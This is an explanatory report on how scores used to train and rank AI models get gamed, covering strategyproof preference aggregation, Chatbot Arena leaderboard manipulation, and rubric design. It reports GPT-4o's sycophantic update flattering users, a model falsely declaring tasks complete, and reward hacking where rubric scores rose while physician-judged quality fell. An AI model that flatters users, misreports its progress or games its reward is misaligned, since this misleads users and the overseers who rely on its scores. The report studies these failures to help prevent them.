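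None of these projects trained a model on criteria from patients or other affected people. The experts were hired or consulted to supply judgements, and the developers decided how to use those judgements.

### Many raters and one developer

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows what can happen when a great many people take part without choosing the measure. The update made the model, then widely used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days.

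According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to ChatGPT added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

An example with invented numbers shows how that could happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on users' approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer scores higher on the main reward alone. If the developer adds users' approval at half weight, the honest answer gets 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.00 and the flattering one gets 0.6 + 0.45 = 1.05, so training now favours the flattering answer.

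This could happen even if every user clicked honestly, because a user can sincerely like an answer that will harm them later. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Users had supplied the judgements, but OpenAI had chosen to ask for instant reactions and had decided how much they should count. If OpenAI had asked users to choose the criteria, some might have said they wanted an assistant that would disagree with them, and then still given flattery a thumbs-up.

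A good written principle did not prevent the problem either. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests before release tracked it. The update did well on the other tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who knew the Model Spec well, felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well to it, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers' doubts modestly support the idea that people who know the goal well are less likely to mistake a measure for it. But the testers could only advise. OpenAI has since promised to block a release over concerns like theirs even when the figures look good, which would give testers something closer to a veto.

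## Can participants or developers manipulate the scores?

Testers with a veto, or patients who help set the weights in a rubric, can use that power to push a score their own way. Suppose three groups are asked how much weight one criterion, brevity, should have on a scale from 0 to 1, and they want 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. If the developer averages these requests, the weight is 0.43. But if the third group claims to want 1.0, the average rises to 0.57, close to the 0.6 it wants.

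The first group can retaliate by claiming 0. The average of 0, 0.5 and 1.0 is 0.5, and the developer can no longer tell whether the first group wanted a low weight or none at all. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019) reject averaging for this reason in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, which studies how residents can divide a public budget.

### When the median removes the gain from lying

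The developer could instead use the median, the middle of the three requests. The weight is then 0.5 whether the third group asks for 0.6 or 1.0. That group can move the median only by asking for less than 0.5, which would take the weight further from 0.6. The second group already has what it wants, and the first can only raise the weight, which it doesn't want. Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences.

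The median is strategyproof, meaning that no group can gain by misreporting the weight it wants, as long as each group has a single ideal weight and likes other weights less the further they are from it. But a group might want brevity to count for either 0.6 or hardly at all, because a middling weight would make a leaflet less complete without making it short. Suppose the median would be 0.5 if this group asked for 0.6, and 0.2 if it asked for 0. If the group prefers 0.2 to 0.5, it gains by asking for 0.

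The median also doesn't limit how many votes a group has. If the third group gets two allied organisations invited and all three ask for 0.6, the median of the five requests is 0.6. Critics' concern that well-organised groups will capture the process therefore still applies.

### Weights that have to add up

A rubric usually has several weights, and only their relative sizes matter, so taking the median of each weight separately can cause problems. For example, three groups might each divide a total weight of 1 among three criteria.

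| | Completeness | Correctness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A wants | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Group B wants | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Group C wants | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Medians | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Medians scaled up to total 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Scaled medians if A claims 1, 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The medians of the honest answers add up to only 0.3, so the developer has to scale them up. This gives group A a reason to claim that it cares only about completeness. The medians for correctness and brevity then fall to zero, and completeness gets all the weight. Group A wanted 0.8, so a weight of 1 suits it much better than 0.33.

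Freeman and colleagues fix this by adding invented votes, one more than the number of real voters, and raising them gradually on every criterion until the medians add up to 1. They prove that nobody can then gain by lying, provided people judge a result by adding up how far each weight is from the one they wanted. In the example, one version of this method gives each criterion a weight of one third, and group A cannot get a better result by lying.

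The condition excludes a group that cares far more about an error in the weight of correctness than about an equal error in the weight of brevity. According to *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (2022), the protection against manipulation fails if the only assumption is that each person has a single ideal result and likes other results less the further they are from it.

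The repair can also make the result worse or less fair. Only one version guarantees a result that can't be improved for some people without making it worse for others, and that version favours majorities. If 100 people want all the weight on completeness and 99 want it all on brevity, it puts all the weight on completeness.

### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out

Developers often have to choose between whole versions of a system, not just set a number. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, applies to such choices when a rule uses people's rankings to pick one of three or more options, any option can win, and people may rank the options in any order. Under such a rule, either one person always decides or somebody can sometimes gain by lying about their ranking. For example, a voter whose favourite candidate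 has no chance may vote for their second choice to keep out the third.

A majority vote between two options is strategyproof, meaning that no voter can gain by misreporting a preference. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply to taking the median of the groups' preferred values for a single weight, because this method assumes that some rankings never occur. For example, it assumes that a group that wants a weight of 0.6 would never prefer 0.2 to 0.5.

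*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to training on human preferences. In its model, each of *k* raters compares a fixed set of pairs of answers. The value of an answer to a rater is a weighted sum of its features, and the developer estimates each rater's weights from that rater's choices. The developer aims to find a policy (a way for the system to behave) that gives the raters the most value on average. A strategic rater chooses as if her weights were different.

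Suppose one rater values only warmth and the other only detail. Answer A has half a point of each, while answer B has three quarters of a point of warmth and no detail. If both raters are honest, the system chooses A, because it is worth 1 point in total and B is worth 0.75. But if the first rater pretends to dislike detail as much as she likes warmth, A appears to be worth 0.5 in total. The system then chooses B, so she gets 0.75 points instead of 0.5, and the other rater gets nothing.

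A single rater can do much more damage than this. Suppose ten raters each get 1 point from answer A and nothing from answer B, while an eleventh gets nothing from A and 0.01 points from B. Answer B also has many exclamation marks, which nobody cares about. If the eleventh rater pretends to love exclamation marks more than ten times as strongly as each of the others likes A, the system switches to B. She gains 0.01 points, and the other ten lose 1 point each. This works because the method adds up how strongly people feel, and a rater can exaggerate her feelings by choosing more consistently than she honestly would.

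### The price of full protection

A developer could insist on a training method that is fully strategyproof. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and a later extension to rules that involve chance imply that such a method must follow one fixed rater, consider only two fixed options, or pick at random among rules of these kinds. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any such method can do *k* times worse than the best policy, where *k* is the number of raters.

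Suppose each of ten raters has a different favourite policy, worth 1 point to her and nothing to anyone else. All ten have the same second choice, worth 0.99 points to each. Picking one rater at random and choosing her favourite produces 1 point in total, while the shared second choice would produce 9.9. This is a worst case, and following one rater loses few points when the raters mostly agree.

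Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for approximate protection. Their method estimates each rater's weights separately and takes the median for each feature. It then picks the policy that does best under the most pessimistic estimates consistent with the data. A rater can still gain a little from errors in the estimates, but the limit on her gain roughly halves when each rater compares four times as many pairs. The chosen policy also approaches the best one as the number of raters grows, provided each makes enough varied comparisons.

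These guarantees assume that the system can change each feature of its behaviour without affecting the others. Under this assumption, the system provides as much as possible of the features most raters like and as little as possible of those most dislike, and nobody can gain by trading one feature against another. The assumption is hard to accept for a medical leaflet, where adding detail makes the text longer. It also rules out the kind of link between criteria that let group A manipulate the medians.

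### When ordinary preference training is strategyproof

In August 2026, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues published a more reassuring result in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They studied ordinary preference training, in which the developer pools all the raters' choices without tracking who made them. In their model, the trained system serves each person as well, on average, as if it picked a rater at random for every question and gave the answer that rater would choose. If raters always choose the answer they prefer, none of them can gain by choosing differently, because a false choice only makes the system more likely to give the answer that rater likes less.

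This doesn't contradict Kleine Buening and colleagues, whose examples depend on raters exaggerating how strongly they feel. If every rater is perfectly consistent, a choice shows only which answer the rater prefers, so raters can't exaggerate the strength of their preference.

Real raters are less consistent, which can let them gain by exaggerating their preferences. Suppose ten raters slightly prefer the warmer of two answers and each picks it 60% of the time. The system then gives the warmer answer about 60% of the time. If one rater starts picking it every time, the system gives her preferred answer 64% of the time.

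The result also requires that the training questions resemble those people ask later, and that the system keep giving varied answers that reflect the mix of raters' choices. If a developer trains the system to give only the highest-scoring answer, the proof no longer applies.

Ignoring strength of feeling also lets a large majority with a slight preference outvote one person whom the answer badly harms. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the resulting loss, compared with the best policy, has no limit in the worst case. They found only limited losses in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, where preferences did not clash in this way.

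### Private tests on a public ranking

Developers can influence a score even when the public does the judging. On the website Chatbot Arena (now Arena), anyone can enter a request, see answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. The operator turns the votes into a score for each model, using the same kind of formula that developers use for a reward model.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on 2 million of these contests and found that developers could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released its Llama 4 models. Medicare practices could similarly leave a patient survey with poor results out of the calculation of their pay.

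Publishing only the best of several versions' scores raises the result even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose luck either adds 10 points to each score or takes 10 away, with equal probability. On average, a single version gains nothing and the better of two gains 5 points. The best of 27 almost certainly gains the full 10.

To test this on the real site, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them.

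Arena replied that the scores of the identical copies differed by no more than the expected statistical noise. That is true, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, but a developer with many entries can exploit that noise. A single pair of copies can't show how much developers typically gain from this.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues ran simulations and reported in one passage that testing ten versions gained a developer about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 gained about 50. Arena objected that the gain depended on a spread of scores the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimates that a developer gains about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrinks to nothing as new votes come in. Even 11 points might move a model up a place or two where scores are as close as they were around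 the identical copies.

Arena denied favouring large companies and said that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for. But it promised to state this explicitly in future, so some smaller developers may not have known they could. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the site, and Arena had a reputation to defend.

Collecting new votes corrects for luck, but not for a developer tailoring its model to voters. Arena argued that any sizeable gain must come from a better model, and that it is good to help developers find their best one. This argument holds only if voters prefer better answers, and users had also liked OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customised to appeal to human preferences.

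Private tests also give developers more of the public's requests and votes to train on. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, which is built from Arena requests. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the models' win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that an AI model judges the answers on ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show that human voters would have preferred the trained models.

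### How the rules changed

The operator has since adopted some safeguards. Since September 2025, it has marked an anonymously tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. That month, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) also introduced a public list of retired models.

Arena (2026) now requires developers that want a score before their model is generally available to confirm in writing that the model on the site is the one they will release. If the released model differs, Arena removes the tested one from the ranking. Arena also now usually shows public models equally often, whereas the 2025 policy favoured those with high or uncertain scores.

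Developers can still test several versions and withdraw one before its score has settled. Arena still reports the results for unreleased models only to the developer. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score and to limit private tests, for example to three versions at a time. The new rules make lucky scores less of a problem, but a developer can still release whichever version voters like best.

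### How often people manipulate scores

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, used more than 100,000 real Arena votes to simulate how dishonest developers and voters could manipulate the rankings through votes, requests and added models. Each method could move some models up by at least 15 places in a ranking of 55, and combining methods could move a model up by as many as 45. Gains of two or three places took less than 2% of the votes.

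*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) shows that developers can gain by entering copies of a model, since each copy gets its own random set of votes. Rankings can also be fragile without any cheating. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing 0.003% of the votes can change the order at the top.

None of these three studies identified anyone cheating. The observed conduct was mostly limited to private testing and Meta's customised entry. Arena removes votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns, but it describes these votes as arbitrary, so many may come from careless voters. It also removes conversations in which people try to find out which model they are talking to. These account for less than 4% of votes, and some of these people may just be curious.

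The clearest evidence that people adapt their feedback to an algorithm comes from a study of music recommendations. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) gave 750 people a music player and told them different things about how it learned their tastes. Those who read that it mainly used likes and dislikes clicked the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as often as those who read that it mainly used listening time. People who expected personal recommendations at the end also behaved differently from those who did not. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they adapted their behaviour on real platforms, and some said they ignored songs they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones.

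These people were trying to improve their own recommendations, which is different from distorting a system that everyone shares. Paid raters may not care how the finished system behaves, and each provides only a small part of the data. Nobody appears to have documented raters misreporting their preferences to steer the training of a real AI system.

Such misreporting would be hard to detect, because honest raters also give puzzling answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often respond without having a real opinion, or form one on the spot. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. A strategyproof method would not fix this, since it only removes the reason to misreport a preference the rater already has. Strategic answers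 may become more common if developers give real power to organised groups, which have more at stake than a paid rater and can coordinate their members' answers.

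## Can measures be open to participants and still be hard to game?

A strategyproof rule can stop people from lying about the weights they want, but it doesn't stop a developer from training for the agreed weights. Hiding the weights and criteria might make that harder, but it would also prevent patients from checking whether their criteria were kept or objecting to the ones that replaced them. The American journalists who felt safer keeping their test data inside the newsroom faced the same choice.

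### The case for secrecy

Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, notes that people cannot game a metric they don't know. A hidden metric can still motivate people if they understand the goal, because they will work on whatever they think the metric is most likely to reward. English hospitals knew when officials would measure emergency waits, which was the only reason they could bring in extra staff for that period.

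However, secrecy tends not to last. People who receive rewards can work out what earned them, and managers whose performance depends on the results have a reason to leak the details. Manheim therefore thinks secrecy works best for a metric that is used once and then replaced, like a school exam with new questions each year. Even then, pupils who know the usual types of question have an advantage. A hidden metric may also seem unfair, and its rewards will seem arbitrary to people who don't understand the goal.

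Secrecy stops working especially fast when a developer trains an AI system. A language model receives so many rewards in training that it can learn what a rubric favours without seeing it, as happened in experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues. Hiding the rubric from patients would therefore do little to stop the model from gaming it. Secrecy is more useful for benchmark questions, which a model could memorise if they appeared in its training data.

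### The case for disclosure

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, draw lessons for AI from computer security, where experts have largely stopped relying on hidden designs. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military communication system should remain secure even if the enemy stole it. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a design can make an attack harder, but they object to depending on this, because the flaws exist whether or not anyone publishes them, and secrecy shuts out outsiders who might have found them. They also argue that when people cannot opt out of a technology, such as an algorithm that helps distribute welfare, openness gives the public grounds for trust even if few people read the details.

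The same reasoning applies to loopholes in a measure. A nurse needs to be able to read the definition of a bed before she can warn that a hospital will count trolleys as beds. Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the developer first and publish it later, so that there is time to fix it. Participants could report loopholes in the same way. Before anyone adopts a metric, Manheim would have people imagine how others could game it.

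Hall and colleagues concede that metrics differ from most of what security experts protect. Publishing a metric can make the system that uses it less useful, and they know of no good parallel to this in security. Programmers can often fix a software flaw completely, but it may be impossible to write a measure that covers everything people value. Hall and colleagues' argument therefore supports publishing what a measure counts more strongly than it supports publishing every test question.

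Disclosing a criterion to the system itself may even make it more honest. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) tested only one language model, in a game where it sometimes declared a quest complete when it wasn't. After the researchers added one sentence on what counted as completion, false declarations fell from 18 in 59 games to none in 58. But the model mostly stopped declaring anything, and it still won none of the 58 games.

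### Public criteria and private questions

Many benchmark developers publish the criteria but keep the questions private. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation in many languages, has a public method and sample questions that were never in the live test. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests models' knowledge of Australian clinical policy, has 30 public questions and 112 private ones.

On AusClinBench, models answered 68.3% of the public questions correctly and 72.0% of the private ones. Memorising the public questions would be expected to raise the public score, but the lower score doesn't rule out memorisation, because the public questions may be harder. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites a cleaner comparison, in which researchers wrote new school mathematics problems to match a well-known public set. Some models' accuracy dropped by up to 13% on the new problems.

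Private questions give only partial protection. M-GATE's developers admit that they don't replace their private questions, so the risk of exposure remains. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) identifies at least five ways contamination can make a score misleading, and concludes that a private test set deals with one of them.

When the test questions are private, participants have to trust whoever picks them. Suppose parents persuade a developer to reward answers that list the signs of a medical emergency, but nearly all the private questions are about mild colds. The parents' criterion is in the public rubric but hardly affects the score. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) raises the general problem that outsiders cannot tell whether better results on a private benchmark reflect real ability or a favourable selection of questions.

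Cruz and Aji propose keeping the tasks secret only until the test is over. The organisers would publish the rules, invite anyone to submit tasks, and seal the ones they chose. Before the test, they would publish a hash, a short code calculated from the sealed file, so that anyone could later check that nobody had altered the file. Developers would hand in their models before seeing the tasks, and the organisers would release everything after scoring. People who wrote tasks could not enter a model in the same round.

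Patients could contribute tasks to such an event and check afterwards how the organisers had used them. But they could object only once the results were out, and the organisers would need new tasks every time. Cruz and Aji would also keep the types of task secret before the event. This secrecy suits a test of general ability better than a check on whether a health chatbot meets criteria everyone has agreed on.

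### Leaving part of the formula open

Another compromise is to publish every criterion but choose at random which ones will count. Manheim argues that this makes gaming harder and less rewarding, though people may find it unfair and confusing.

Choosing measures at random also makes honest work less rewarding. Suppose a clinic can raise each of two measures either honestly or with a trick, and only one of them, drawn at random, will count. The draw halves the average return on both tricks and honest work, so a clinic that cares only about its average score has no new reason to be honest. A random draw helps more if it allows better checking. An auditor who can check only one measure thoroughly could draw it after the year has ended, so the clinic would know during the year that either one might be checked thoroughly.

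Manheim also considers deciding some details afterwards. A health service could agree on five measures with clinics and patients, then set the weights at the end of the year or discard a measure that showed signs of gaming. A clinic that had gamed that measure would have wasted its effort. But whoever sets the weights could use them to favour somebody, as powerful American chief executives seem to have favoured themselves.

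Manheim therefore wants an outsider to make these decisions and most of the formula to stay fixed. The organisers could also commit in advance to a random draw, so that nobody has a choice to abuse. Even so, participants would be approving a range of possible formulas, and clinics would find out what counted too late to learn much from it.

### Removing criteria at random during training

*Rubric Dropout* describes a test of random selection in AI training. At each training step, a program removed a random share of the criteria from each rubric, leaving at least three. It scored all answers to the same request on the same remaining criteria to keep the comparison fair.

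The researchers trained small Qwen3 models on medical and science requests, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the models on different requests and rubrics, and had both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the answers. Without dropout, the largest model's medical score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its score from the training judge kept rising, to 72%.

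| Criteria removed at each step | Medical score, stronger judge | Science score, stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |
| About 60% | 27.7% | Not tested |

These are averages for the largest model late in training, from step 400 to step 600 (or 540 in the last row). Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the stronger judge's score fell from its peak by 21.5 points without dropout and by 16.4 points when the program removed half of the criteria.

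On average, each criterion keeps its share of the reward under dropout, as each measure does in the clinic example. The researchers suggest that dropout works by making rewards less steady for an answer that relies on one trick than for one that is better in many ways. They offer this as an intuition and have not established it.

The medical gains may be due to chance, because the researchers ran almost every set-up only once. The medium-sized model with half of the medical criteria removed scored 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in a second, compared with 23.2% without dropout. That 3.1-point difference between identical runs is larger than the 1.9-point gain in the table. The science gains of six to seven points are less likely to be due to chance.

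Rubrics often contain several criteria that reward the same thing in different words, which weakens the method. If three criteria all reward a clear layout, and each has a 50% chance of removal, at least one remains seven times in eight, so a trick that makes answers look tidy usually still raises the score. When the researchers removed similar criteria together, scores were 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than with ordinary dropout. However, the 2.8-point gain came from the medium-sized medical model, and comparing that model's earlier runs shows a loss of 1.1 points instead.

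Dropout allows the whole rubric to be public, which is a clear advantage for participants, but their criteria count only some of the time. A parent may not accept training steps that don't penalize an answer for leaving out the signs of an emergency. The researchers mention exempting some criteria from removal but did not test this. Participants could choose which criteria to exempt.

### Revising criteria as the system changes

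People can also revise a measure once they have seen how others respond to it. Manheim recommends scheduling these reviews in advance, because a metric that works well at first can go wrong as behaviour changes. Regular reviews let participants object to effects they have seen, which is easier than predicting them. But the reviews take more of participants' time, and frequent changes to a measure make it hard to compare results from year to year.

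In AI training, rubrics can be revised at every step. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, started with rubrics written by people. Each time a request came up in training, OpenAI's o3-mini compared eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the current model and one from an earlier version. It looked for differences that the rubric missed, including signs of gaming, and added about eight new criteria.

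On AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judge compares answers, the added criteria raised the trained model's win rate from 46.4% to 55.0%. When corrected for answer length, the win rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so longer answers may explain much of the gain. Still, training on the human-written rubrics alone had not improved the corrected rate. On new requests with human-written rubrics, the added criteria raised scores by about two points.

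*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) revises existing criteria instead of adding new ones. The method pauses training at intervals, gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the model often fails, and rewrites unclear ones. A rewrite must keep the original meaning and bring the judge's decisions closer to those of a "reference panel" on 20 test cases. By the end of training, the method had revised 4,727 (45%) of 10,448 physician-written criteria from HealthBench.

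No physician reviewed the rewrites. GPT-5.4-mini proposed them, checked their meaning, acted as the reference panel and judged the answers in training. This is weak review, especially as Fan and Yoon had found that GPT-5.4-mini often credits answers for content they don't contain. When they deleted the content that had earned the credit, the model still gave it 69.8% of the time.

A small model trained with the revisions and some extra checks on answers scored 13.0 for accuracy on the hardest HealthBench conversations, compared with 10.6 after ordinary training and 8.8 before any training. A rival training method that did not revise rubrics reached 13.3. When Fan and Yoon trained a new model on the final rubric alone, it scored only 9.0. They conclude that the sequence of revisions matters as well as the final wording. If so, participants would learn little from the published final rubric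 about what had shaped the model. The low score is also no evidence that the rewritten criteria express the physicians' aims better than the originals did. However, each of these scores comes from a single run.

### What a human panel could do

People could not simply take over o3-mini's comparisons. One of the two datasets that Rezaei and colleagues used had 1,500 requests, and training went through it three times, with eight comparisons per request each time, for a total of 36,000. At five minutes per comparison, a panel would need 3,000 hours, and training would have to wait for it at every step.

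A panel could manage a slower schedule. If training paused ten times and the panel read 50 answers at each pause, each member would need about 42 hours in total. The panel could describe what was going wrong, for example that answers had begun to bury urgent advice. A model could then turn that description into criteria for individual requests, and the panel could check a random sample of the criteria. The model would still choose much of the wording, but people would decide what counted as a fault.

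Fan and Yoon's method already pauses at suitable points, and people could judge the 20 test cases for a proposed rewrite in an afternoon. The listed settings allow at most one proposal per pause, which a panel could easily handle, but this is hard to reconcile with 4,727 revised criteria. At 20 cases each, that many revisions would take almost 95,000 judgements. Neither project tested a human panel, so it is unknown how much of the benefit would remain on a slower schedule.

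### How gaming shows itself

Even with these compromises, it is still necessary to check for gaming. The usual sign is that the score keeps rising while a measure that does not affect anyone's reward stays flat or falls. The unannounced visits to Ugandan schools provided such a measure, as did the judges without a rubric in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues.

Suppose a developer trains a system to write leaflets for patients. At each of five checks, an auditor gives leaflets to a new group of patients and records how many find the right dose within a minute.

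| Check | Rubric score | Patients who find the right dose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 60% |
| 2 | 60 | 68% |
| 3 | 70 | 72% |
| 4 | 80 | 71% |
| 5 | 90 | 64% |

The leaflets improve on both measures up to the third check. After that, the rubric score rises another 20 points, while the share of patients who find the dose falls eight points. A developer who saw only the rubric score would keep training, although the third version was probably the best.

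The auditor needs enough patients to tell a real fall from chance. With 100 at each check, the margin of error for the difference between the third and fifth checks is about 13 points, so a fall of eight points could easily be chance. With 400 at each check, the margin is about six points, which a fall of eight would exceed.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a large gap of this kind. After training on medical rubrics, a small model's score on detailed rubrics for individual conversations rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on criteria that physicians had agreed on, and that the researchers had kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the answer should not bury advice to seek care in a mass of text.

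The researchers traced part of the damage to the incentive formula. When the formula adds up points, a model can make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting several easy ones. The researchers recovered about a third of the loss by grouping the criteria, without rewording them, and giving credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. Participants who choose the criteria but have no say in how the developer combines them may therefore still get a system that serves them badly.

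A gap between two measures is not enough to show gaming, because one judge may be stricter than the other throughout. As *Rubric Dropout* points out, a constant bias cannot make one score fall while the other rises. A bias that changes with the answers can, for example if a judge marks down long answers and the answers grow longer. An untargeted measure may also stay flat because it was already near its maximum, or because the system improved in a way the measure doesn't cover. Someone therefore has to read the answers before concluding that a measure was gamed.

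### Who should hold the untargeted measure

The developer is a poor choice to collect the data, because it gains from a good result and could train its system to the measure or publish only favourable figures. Managers who share the credit for high scores have a similar conflict of interest. Patients are well placed to choose the outcome, since they know whether finding the dose matters more than reading the leaflet quickly. But a patients' group that helped write the rubric may not want to discover that the rubric failed. It is probably best for affected people to choose the outcome and for an outside body, whose income doesn't depend on the result, to collect the data.

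That body could announce in advance which outcome it will measure, keep the dates and test cases private, and release the data afterwards. A few patients' representatives could inspect the cases in confidence before then, though other patients would have to trust them. The body would also need access to the developer's training records. *Benchmark Contamination* notes that some contamination happens during a particular training run, so nobody can rule it out when a benchmark is released, and that the organisation publishing the score is the one that can disclose it.

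The holder should not report every result to the developer, who could otherwise try many versions and release the one with the best patient results. The measure would then have become a target, and the best score could be partly luck, as on Chatbot Arena. A fresh group of patients should test the chosen version before release. The holder also needs the power to delay that release or publish its objections. OpenAI's expert testers lacked this power when they had doubts about the flattering update to GPT-4o.
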